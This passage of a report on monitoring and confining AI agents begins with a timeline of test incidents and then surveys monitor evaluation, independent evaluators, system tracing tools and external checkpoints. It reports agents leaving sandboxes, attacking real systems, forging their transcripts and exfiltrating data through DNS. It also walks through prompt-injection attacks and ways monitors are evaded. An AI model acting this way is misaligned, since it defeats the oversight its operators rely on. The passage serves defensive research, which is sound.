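| May | Agents leave each other messages in a service meant for storing software packages |
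| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices this and the messages |
| 27 June | Monitoring detects agents scanning the network; the tests continue |
| 10–13 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's production systems and download four private code repositories |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the tests involved, yet OpenAI has reported that monitoring misses less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic. Both can be true, because every run counts equally towards that percentage, however dangerous it is. In a million runs, monitoring could miss nearly 1,000, and all of those could be cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards.

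This was another failure to connect a monitor, since OpenAI had inside access to its own agents' weights, reasoning text and activations. The incident doesn't show how well the reasoning monitors would have worked, because they weren't running. OpenAI did have boundary evidence. It noticed the internet access and the network scans weeks before the attack but let the tests continue. It has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

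The agents' transcripts were also unreliable. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 per cent of agent activity was missing because software environments had restarted or runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to falsify the commands and results recorded for their tool calls. The investigators found such techniques in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed.

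If a transcript were forged perfectly, a monitor that reads only the transcript couldn't tell a harmful call from a harmless one. A boundary record of system events that the agent can't alter would still contain the real command, even if that record were much less detailed than the harness's transcript.

The investigators themselves had limited access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They could not query the model involved or directly read infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, according to Semafor, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint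 that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. Its models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the test environment, run by another company, was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation.

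A monitor that read only those instructions would have had the same false information as the model. Here again, though, a monitor with the right access would have had the information needed to detect the problem. A record of outgoing connections would have shown that the tests were reaching the internet. One internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, so the agents' context sometimes contained evidence too.

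Anthropic searched 141,006 test sessions for similar cases but missed a fourth incident, from January, because its review had left out some sessions. It found the incident when it examined those sessions. A search that finds nothing therefore means little unless it is clear which sessions it covered.

Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three real organisations during tests in May, through an unintended internet connection. Google said the model stopped in all three cases. Raftari treats the causes as provisional because Google had not published a technical report, so these cases are weak evidence of what a monitor could have detected.

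### How developers measure their monitors

Much of the monitoring inside AI companies happens after the fact. A model reads transcripts of finished actions and flags suspicious ones, and further filters narrow these down for human reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about these systems. Both companies test their systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to include the kinds of harm a misaligned agent might cause.

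For an attack to reach somebody who acts on it, several steps have to succeed. The share of attacks that do so can be written as

D = c × f × s × r

where c is the share of attacks that occur in monitored activity, f the share of those that the monitor flags, s the share of flagged attacks that survive the later filters, and r the share of those that reviewers recognise. Anthropic has reported values of f above 80 per cent. If f is 0.8 and, purely for illustration, c is 0.9, s is 0.75 and r is 0.9, then D is about 49 per cent. If an attack takes place where no monitor is running, c is zero for that attack and the other numbers don't matter.

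GovAI points out that Anthropic doesn't report how many synthetic attacks reach human review. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages and that it sometimes updates the filters without measuring how many attacks they discard.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This may mean little if employees notice only obvious cases. If employees noticed ten of 100 harmful runs, a monitor that caught only those ten would still score perfectly on this measure.

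Synthetic attacks may also be easier to detect than real ones. Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses during training and found that the monitor reliably detected about 90 per cent of known reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. When Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while seeing the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, since a model in training wouldn't normally see the monitor's reasoning.

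Inside access can help a connected monitor catch much more harmful behaviour. METR found that access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share caught from 52 to 80 per cent. Outsiders can't work out D for either company from the published figures. GovAI recommends that developers report the share of activity they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

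### Are the promised evaluators in place?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". By late November, both companies had started, but OpenAI's arrangements fell well short of employee-like access.

Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Six METR researchers would also have access at Anthropic, but a security specialist quoted in Global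 Security Mag's October article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people could examine only a small part of what the company produces.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower than a general inspection:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the scale as six people for four months.
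- Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on their task, the assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, which is much more than they could get by querying a finished model. But none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others,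 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter author thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second METR review of OpenAI's monitoring might be the best of the four at revealing unconnected monitors, but in November METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on its scope. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

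### The case against wider access

Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders can read, since evaluators inside a company may learn how it trains its models and later work for a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication because of such concerns. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not approve whole reports. But a trade secret may also be evidence about a model's risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes letting evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

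Inside access also creates a security risk, because somebody who steals an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment. Outside testing can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI (2026) reported that test setups at two of its testing partners had let models act beyond the intended limits.

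Special hardware could let auditors test a model without receiving its weights. The hardware produces a signed statement of which code is running, which both sides can check. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The extra computation was estimated at under 5 per cent, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. But the auditors still had to trust Google, because they couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services signed and verified the statement.

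Users' privacy is harder to protect with a contract between a developer and an auditor, because the office assistant's context contains mail from people who never agreed to let either party read it. Auditors may need little customer data to test monitoring on a developer's internal agents, but they could need real conversations to test it on customers' agents. Removing names and addresses would protect some people, but it could also remove the evidence an auditor needs, which in the planted message is the recipient's address.

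## How much can better outside observation recover?

A company that can't read its model's activations still controls the machine its agent runs on, where it can record much more than the messages passing through the mail gateway. Interpreting the record is harder, because a trace of system events doesn't show what the events were for. Security researchers call this mismatch between low-level records and their meaning the semantic gap.

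*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why the gap is wide for agents. Ordinary computer systems have layers, and each can apply rules in its own terms. For example, an operating system decides which programs may write to which folders, and a browser decides which websites receive a cookie. An agent turns a request in plain language directly into commands, with no layer in between that handles concepts such as "sensitive data". In one attack the paper describes, instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code leak a developer's secret keys through a network command that needed no approval. A system record would list the command but would not identify part of its text as a key.

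### Rebuilding a machine's state from outside

The same problem arose earlier in monitoring whole computers. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) points out that a monitor installed on a computer can observe its programs and files, but an intruder can disable it. A monitor on the network is safer but receives only the traffic. The paper's solution, called virtual machine introspection, is to run the computer as a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a small program that can read all of its memory. An intrusion detector outside the virtual machine uses this program to inspect it, and software inside can't reach either one.

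The detector receives raw memory, processor registers and disk blocks, so it can't directly look up which programs are running. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, found the list of programs in memory by using a library that described how the operating system arranges its data. Without this kind of knowledge, complete data can be misleading. Livewire also searched memory for text typical of known attack tools. The name of one tool, "adore", works well for searching files, but it was too general for searching all of memory and caused false alarms.

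One of Livewire's tests, the "lie detector", compared the list of running programs reported by the computer with the list rebuilt from memory. If a program appeared only in the rebuilt list, something on the computer was hiding it. The test worked regardless of which component the intruder had altered. It was especially effective against rootkits, tools that hide an intruder's programs.

The reconstruction can fail if an intruder changes how the operating system arranges its data. The detector might then keep checking a table that the operating system no longer uses. Garfinkel and Rosenblum blocked the most obvious such changes but acknowledged that others remained possible. Jain, Baig and colleagues reviewed the field's first twelve years in *SoK* and concluded that much of the later progress relied on trusting the monitored operating system again. A monitor placed outside that system is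 protected from tampering but may still depend on the system to interpret what it observes.

### Joining model traffic to system events

AgentSight, which captures both an agent's decrypted model traffic and its system events, applies a similar idea to agents. A filter in the operating system keeps only events from the agent, the programs it started, the programs those started, and so on.

AgentSight then uses three clues to link each reply from the model to the events it may have caused. It tracks which program launched which, so it can connect a script to the agent that started it. It treats events that follow a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds as possible results of that reply. It also checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply appear in the later events. Finally, a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, receives the combined record and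 returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three cases. In the first, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, 3,153 merged events from a team of six coding agents showed that some of them were delaying each other by locking the same files.

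AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9 per cent over three coding tasks, from 0.4 per cent for compiling code to 4.9 per cent for writing it. These figures do not include the second model's analysis.

The cases show that a joined record can contain enough evidence to detect an attack, but three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false positive rate. The attack was also relatively easy for this method to detect, because building a program doesn't require sending a list of accounts to a stranger. The planted note creates no such mismatch between the task and the action, and AgentSight would capture the same prompt that morning whether the note was planted or the user had dictated the address.

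Older records, if the company kept them, would be more useful because they would include the prompt containing the stranger's email, followed by the assistant's change to its notes. AgentSight could link the model's reply to that change, but the clues it uses aren't designed to link the change to a message sent weeks later. An investigator who already suspected the message could search the old prompts for the address.

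### Following influence through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, deal with a narrower problem, in which an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. A family tree of programs can't connect the two, because the agent didn't start the program that read the file. Agent-Warden therefore gives every program and file a marker, which is 1 for the monitored agent and initially 0 for everything else. When influence passes from u to v, the marker of v changes to

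m′(v) = m(v) ∨ m(u)

where ∨ means "or", so the new marker is 1 if either of the old ones was. Influence passes from a program to any program it starts, from a program to a file it writes, and from a file to a program that reads it. When a program ends, influence also passes back to the program that started it, even if that program never used the result.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program on the same machine then read it. Cui and colleagues compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, which records the events an application reports about itself. Langfuse's trace didn't include the independent program, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain of events in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor. Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. They had decided in advance what the chain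 would be, so the test shows that the rules work as designed but not how well they would expose an unknown attack.

Agent-Warden would not distinguish the planted note from the requested one. The assistant wrote both, so the notes file would carry a marker in either case. The marker shows that the agent influenced a file, but not who influenced the agent. Starting the marker at the stranger's email wouldn't help much, because the marker would pass to the assistant when the assistant read the email, and then to every file the assistant wrote afterward. File markers also disappear when the machine restarts, so they might be gone before the assistant sends the report.

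### Causes that leave no event

An operator who ran both tools would have the prompt, the reply, and most of what happened on the machine afterwards. Neither tool records how the model turned the prompt into the reply, which for a commercial model happens in the provider's data centre. The record doesn't show which part of the prompt affected the reply, though rerunning the agent with parts of the prompt removed might. If a phrase in the prompt triggered a backdoor in the model, the record would include the phrase but wouldn't show that it was a trigger.

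The tools also miss some activity on the machine. Agent-Warden doesn't cover files that a program maps directly into its memory, some newer methods of reading and writing, or information sent through timing. AgentSight captures prompts only if the agent encrypts them with a library that AgentSight has attached a probe to. Other causes of an agent's actions leave no trace on the machine. If the user agreed over the phone to send the auditor the report, no improvement in system tracing would recover that conversation.

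### When does another record help?

Mahran's criterion for a useful extra monitor, that it must separate two situations the existing ones confuse, also applies to records. Write s ≡ᵢ s′ if record i gives the same reading in situations s and s′. If a company already has records 1 to n, adding record n + 1 helps exactly when there is a pair of situations for which

s ≡ᵢ s′ for every i ≤ n, but not s ≡ₙ₊₁ s′

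The table applies this to four situations in which the assistant sends the same report to the same outside address. The mail gateway can't tell any of them apart.

| How the address got into the notes | Is it in the incoming mail archive? | Memory log without sources | Recorded source of the note | Does the user confirm the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user dictated it | No | Assistant saved the address | User | Yes |
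| The user dictated it, and the auditor had also emailed it | Yes | Assistant saved the address | User | Yes |
| The user told the assistant to copy it from the auditor's email | Yes | Assistant saved the address | Outside mail | Yes |
| A stranger's email planted it | Yes | Assistant saved the address | Outside mail | No |

A memory log that omits sources doesn't help here, because its entry is the same in all four situations. The mail archive distinguishes the planted address from one that the user dictated and nobody emailed. If the auditor also emailed the dictated address, the archive is not enough, but a record of the note's source is. If the user had the assistant copy the address from the auditor's email, the source record fails too, as MemLineage's labels did.

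Verifying who sent each email could help with this last pair if the company knows which senders are its auditors. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where something came from, not that it is safe. A valid signature on the stranger's email would only prove that the stranger sent it.

The user's confirmation distinguishes the planted address from all three harmless situations. Mahran's criterion counts every pair of situations, but to stop this attack the company only needs to tell harmful situations from harmless ones. If the user's answers are reliable, the other records add nothing to its ability to do that.

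The user's answers may not be reliable, since people sometimes approve requests they don't understand. If the user always clicks "yes", the last column is the same in all four situations and the company has to rely on the note's source again. Asking about every message would probably make users more likely to always click "yes". The company could ask only when a note came from outside mail, so the user wouldn't be asked in the two situations where they dictated the address.

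### Checking records against each other

A hijacked assistant might be able to falsify one of these records. Suppose it can write whatever it likes in the field for a note's source. Mahran proves that an agent that controls only record j can make an observer mistake situation s for situation s′ exactly when

s ≡ᵢ s′ for every i ≠ j, but not s ≡ⱼ s′

In other words, the agent can hide only a difference that all the other records miss.

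In the planted situation, the assistant could change the source from "outside mail" to "user". If the company doesn't ask the user, its records then match the harmless situation in which the user dictated the address and the auditor had also emailed it. The assistant couldn't make it look as though nobody had emailed the address, because the archive contains the stranger's email. If the company does ask, the source field lists the user as the source but the user doesn't confirm the recipient, and no row of the table has that combination.

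This result holds only if the company compares the records and the assistant has no influence on the other records. A gate that reads only the source field would let the message through. If the assistant wrote the confirmation request, it could ask whether to send the report to "the usual recipients", and the user would probably agree, so a separate program should show the user the actual address.

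For the same reason, asking a model to explain its actions in its own output doesn't add an independent record. A log the model can't write to does add one, and so does an activation probe, to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads.

The proof also assumes that the records outside the agent's control are accurate. A user who dictated an address months ago may have forgotten it and refuse to confirm it, so a contradiction means that at least one record is wrong, but not necessarily that there was an attack.

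### Weighing evidence the agent wrote

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes rules for handling such contradictions but reports no experiments. In one example, an agent reports that a sensitive tool call failed, but the gateway recorded sending the call and the outside system recorded receiving it. If the company's rules accept those two records as sufficient evidence, the monitor treats the call as having happened and reports the agent's conflicting statement separately. Without such a rule, the monitor leaves open whether the call happened, because a conflict doesn't show which record is wrong.

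The agent's statement deserves less weight because a hijacked agent can write it regardless of what happened. If a hijacked assistant reports "sent to the auditor as requested" as often as an honest one, the report doesn't change the odds that an attack occurred. A digital signature would show that nobody had altered the statement, but not that it was true.

Such statements are still worth keeping, because a false one may conflict with other records. Livewire's lie detector relied on such conflicts, and a system record could expose the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack. But this method detects only lies, and the office assistant can truthfully say that it sent the monthly report to every address in its notes, including the planted one.

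Agreement between records can also mislead if the records share a weakness. For example, a hijacked agent might be able to alter two logs kept on the same machine. Brömme treats agreement as stronger evidence when the records come from systems that an attacker would have to compromise separately.

AgentSight's second model has a related weakness. It reads some of the same emails and web pages as the agent, so an attacker's text could include instructions for the monitor too. A one-way connection would stop the agent from changing the monitor's settings, but the attacker's text would still reach the monitor. Brömme recommends giving such a model no control over the rules or the stored evidence, and not counting its output as independent confirmation.

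Missing records also need careful interpretation. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve each report that leaves it, and its monitor finds approvals for 17 of 20 reports. The approval log was working for one of the other three reports but contained no entry, and it was down for the remaining two. Brömme would call the approval with no entry "unobserved" and the other two "unknown", a difference that the overall rate of 85 per cent does not show. Even the unobserved approval may have taken place, because the manager could have given it by phone.

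## Can outside enforcement prevent harm that monitoring cannot detect?

A company that can't tell a requested message from a planted one can still limit which messages its assistant can send. Suppose the mail gateway delivers reports only to staff and to auditors on a list kept by the finance department. The gateway then blocks the planted message because the stranger isn't on the list, and it can do this without a record of where the address came from.

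A checkpoint of this kind compares each action with a rule and blocks or allows it, whatever the agent's reasons. The lemma about indistinguishable situations still applies, so if the user asks the assistant to send the report to a new auditor who isn't on the list yet, the gateway blocks that message too. The company may accept this because a delayed report usually does less harm than a leaked one.

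### Three requirements for a checkpoint

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out what makes such a check reliable. He called the mechanism a reference monitor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply his three requirements to AI agents:

- Every relevant action has to pass the check, which security researchers call complete mediation.
- The program under the check must be unable to alter it.
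- The check has to be small and simple enough for people to verify.

A rule in the agent's prompt, such as "write only in the project folder", fails all three requirements for reliable enforcement. The model may not follow it, untrusted text in the same context may override it, and nobody can verify how a neural network will apply it.

Moving the check outside the model helps with each requirement. The software that carries out tool calls can refuse a call regardless of what the model writes. If that software runs under another account or on another machine, the agent cannot edit it directly. A list of permitted recipients is much easier to verify than a model's weights.

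### Checks in three coding agents

Li and colleagues tested how well such checks work in three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the software itself would block an action. In others, the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose the actions in all three agents.

Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the agent's most permissive mode, but a shell command could still write there. When the model chose the actions, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Network checks had the same gap. The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents.

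The agents could also tamper with files that later sessions rely on. In the most permissive mode, all three could edit their own settings, and two could rewrite their own transcripts. The tests did not show that the agents applied the changed settings. When resuming a saved session, all three accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user. Codex CLI and Claude Code have stricter default modes, which use a sandbox and approval prompts respectively.

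Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second language model approve actions. When that model's reply was broken or missing, both agents blocked the action in every test. With a working model, they approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. However, the approving model reads text the agent wrote, and Codex CLI stores its verdict in a file the agent can change. Li and colleagues didn't try to get a harmful action approved, so they don't know how often this would succeed.

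They conclude that placing a check outside the model is "necessary but not sufficient". The experiments mainly support the claim that it is not sufficient, since the checks that failed were already outside the model. The claim that it is necessary rests on the argument from Anderson's requirements.

A check outside the agent is only as safe as the barrier between them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines. Its design puts the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines that the processor isolates from each other and from the host's operating system. Even an agent that took over its whole virtual machine could not change the supervisor's rules or logs. In a prototype, file access and short network messages slowed by less than 15 per cent, but network bandwidth fell by half or more.

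### Holding an action until more is known

A checkpoint that must allow or block an action immediately may not have enough evidence. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody commits a change to the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work. But this hook tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, which becomes apparent only when it runs.

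Their system, Kairos, can postpone the decision. It works in four steps:

1. Isolate the agent in a small virtual machine. Changes to the project's files, network traffic and the user's terminal all pass through a monitor on the host machine. A tool call, a shell command and a script all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operation, so switching from one to another doesn't avoid the check.
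2. Hold doubtful effects. Kairos puts file changes in a copy that only the agent sees. If the agent sends a request that would change something on a server, Kairos keeps the request back and gives the agent a stand-in reply, so that it can continue working. A request for a web page can't wait like this because the agent needs the contents, so Kairos has to decide before sending it.
3. Decide. A reviewer, which can be a person or a second language model, receives the user's task, the held effects, the origins of their values and a record of what the agent has done.
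4. Release or discard. Kairos carries out the approved effects, discards the rest and tells the agent which ones it discarded.

Most effects never need a reviewer, because the operator's policy settles them:

- Refuse the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
- Release it if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the recipient may receive any sensitive data it contains.
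- Defer it in all other cases.

The reviewer can release only deferred effects and cannot overrule a refusal. In the hook example, the policy defers the installation. When the agent then commits a change, the hook runs and tries to send the key, and the policy refuses. The reviewer now has the evidence to discard the hook.

The delay lets the monitor observe more, because a harmless hook and a harmful one may look the same at installation but different a minute later. The delay helps only if the difference appears while Kairos is still holding back the effect. In the office example, no such difference appears, so the reviewer would have to ask the user.

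### What Kairos guarantees

Kairos guarantees that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, provided that the isolation works, the host is trustworthy and the monitor covers every exit. Kairos logs and releases all traffic to the model's provider, so the operator also has to trust the provider.

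The guarantees don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. Kairos traces values by matching text, and Hempel and colleagues assume that a hijacked agent doesn't disguise those values. If the agent encoded a secret differently, the text would no longer match and the policy might not treat the secret as sensitive.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, or about 17 of 629. In another test, an attacker rewrote each injected instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with a published figure of 52.4 per cent without a defence. The successful ones targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own. MELON and FIDES had trouble with these tasks too.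 The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker with more information might do better.

None of these tests used the virtual machine, so the attack rates measure how well Kairos makes decisions, not how well it confines an agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so an adapter passed their names and arguments to Kairos. At a real boundary, Kairos would instead receive file operations and network requests, which support fewer kinds of rule and would probably lead to more deferrals.

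The researchers separately measured the delay that confinement adds, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. This is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. In the benchmark, the reviewer increased the number of tokens by 17.7 per cent in runs without an attack and 33.6 per cent in runs with one.

### Deciding only what leaves the machine

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that makes simpler decisions than Kairos. The agent works in a virtual machine with no network card, and everything it sends out has to go through a few exits that the host controls. At each exit, a program that the agent can't reach decides what may pass and signs a record of the decision. Anyone can later check that nobody has altered the record.

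Tracekit Box also limits the agent's authority by keeping passwords and keys out of the virtual machine. The agent has only a placeholder, which the host replaces with the real key in requests to the service that key is for. If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a useless string.

Kairos holds only doubtful file changes, but Tracekit Box holds all of them until the job ends, then checks every changed file before writing any to the user's project. If the agent tries to contact a host that isn't on the approved list, a person has two minutes to allow the connection.

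Ghosh accepts that much of the activity inside the machine will go unrecorded. If the agent runs a script containing a hundred commands, the record may contain only one command and whatever the script sent through the exits. Tracekit Box also controls which hosts the agent contacts, but not what it sends them. Ghosh prefers this design to a monitor inside the virtual machine because a hijacked agent could shut such a monitor down or feed it false information. The choice makes sense if the agent can cause harm only through an exit and the list of approved hosts is short.

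The evidence so far comes from the developer's own tests. The system passed all 13 end-to-end checks, which included attempts to reach a forbidden address and to send a key in the wrong part of a request. Each check was a fixed script, and nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent that is trying to get out.

### Two assumptions behind the guarantees

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove what a complete checkpoint can guarantee. The operator writes a contract C that specifies the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of effect, the budgets, and who may receive which data. The monitor lets an effect e through only if it satisfies every part of the contract, given the effects e₁, …, eₙ that it has already allowed. For a resource r with budget B(r), the condition is

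costᵣ(e) + costᵣ(e₁) + … + costᵣ(eₙ) ≤ B(r)

If the budget for one supplier were €5,000, the monitor would block the sixth €900 payment in the earlier example, even though each payment looks ordinary.

The theorem is that, for any finite sequence of effects the agent proposes, the effects that the monitor lets through satisfy the contract C. The proof is by induction on the number of proposed effects. An empty sequence satisfies C, and each further proposal either adds nothing or adds an effect that C permits. The proof holds even if the model is hijacked or contains a backdoor.

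The theorem assumes complete mediation. If R is the set of relevant effects that really happen, and M the set that the monitor checks beforehand, this means

R ⊆ M

Ghosh cites a case, reported by OpenAI in September 2026, in which this assumption failed. A research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by sending data through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The sandbox's network filter didn't cover DNS, so even perfect filtering rules would not have stopped the agent. Tracekit Box closes this route by looking up names on the host, so the virtual machine can't make DNS queries.

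Even if every action reaches the checkpoint, an action may do more than it appears to. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write Req(a) for the effects that action a requests, as the checkpoint understands them, and Eff(S, a) for the effects it produces when the system is in state S. They require that

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

This assumption can fail when a tool stays the same but the remote program behind it changes. For example, the outside service behind the assistant's mail tool might start copying every message to a partner company. The checkpoint would receive the same call as before and allow it.

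An allowed service can also forward data to other hosts by design. An optional setting in Tracekit Box lets agents download packages for the Go programming language through a service that fetches them from other hosts. Ghosh warns that an agent could use this service to send data to an unapproved host. An operator can test the outbound connections from its own machine, but it has much less control over what a remote service does with a request.

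### When an agent gains new powers

Suppose the office assistant installs a connector to the company's payment service. The assistant can now make payments but hasn't made any yet, so a monitor that checks only payments would not detect the change.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *AI Space Physics* that such growth in authority should count as an event at the boundary, with its own decision and record. They define a system's reach as every sequence of outside actions it could take within a given number of steps under its current rules. Installing the connector adds sequences that include payments, even though nothing outside the company has changed.

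Their definition covers changes to an agent's tools and permissions, new sub-agents, and new connections between agents. It also covers loosening a rule, such as raising the assistant's limit for a single invoice from €1,000 to €10,000. They deliberately made the test for structural changes broad, so it also flags some changes that add no authority. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how many of these events an operator would have to review.

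A practical reason to decide at installation is that someone can settle once whether the assistant should be able to make payments at all, before it makes a series of payments that each look ordinary. Without such a decision, authority may pass from one agent to another unnoticed. In all 45 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder whenever its parent could.

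Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed ceiling, B, on everything an agent may do. If the system proposes a new set of permissions, P_new, the checkpoint grants only the part that lies within the ceiling:

P = P_new ∩ B

If B doesn't include payments, the checkpoint blocks them even after the assistant has installed the connector. A good record can earn the agent more of the permissions within B, but only the user can raise B. Zhang and Zhang leave that decision to the user because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results and task histories.

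They also let the user specify which changes a permission should survive. A permission might lapse if somebody replaces the agent's model, even if the next action is within the ceiling. It might also lapse when the same agent moves from testing code to publishing it, because the consequences are different. They haven't tested the scheme, and they acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose because a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

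### Harm within permitted actions

Even a checkpoint that meets both assumptions lets through harmful actions that its rules permit. For example, the assistant that reveals a company sale by proposing three o'clock instead of four sends an ordinary message to someone it is allowed to write to. David and colleagues' contracts don't cover this leak, because they restrict which kinds of effects an agent can have and on which targets, but don't check a message's content or the agent's intent. Abdollahi and colleagues' guarantees also exclude the intent behind permitted actions and the misuse of authorised services.

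Tighter rules can prevent some of this harm. For example, a separate program could pick the meeting time at random from the user's free hours, so that the time no longer depends on the secret. But then the assistant could not choose a time that suits both people, and if it still writes the rest of the message, it could reveal the secret through its choice of words.

The AgentDojo results show how much stricter limits can reduce the useful work an agent does. Two of the defences in the table limit which tool calls an agent can make. Progent uses rules that a language model derives from the user's task, and CaMeL follows a plan fixed in advance. The strict version of Kairos refuses everything that the normal version would defer.

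| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The strict version stopped about as many attacks as the normal one but completed only half as many tasks. The policy therefore provided most of the security, while holding effects for a reviewer kept the agent useful. Kairos appears to complete more tasks than the unprotected agent, but the difference is only about two tasks out of 97, and the researchers ran each version only once.

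In runs without an attack, the policy released 83 per cent of effects immediately. If deferrals were independent, a task with four effects would have only a 47 per cent chance of avoiding one, so the policy could still stop about half of such tasks even though it releases most individual effects.

CaMeL let through about one of 629 attacks, compared with about 17 for Kairos, but when there was no attack, it completed fewer than half as many tasks as Kairos. A company might accept fewer completed tasks from an assistant that handles payments, but probably not from one that only drafts replies.

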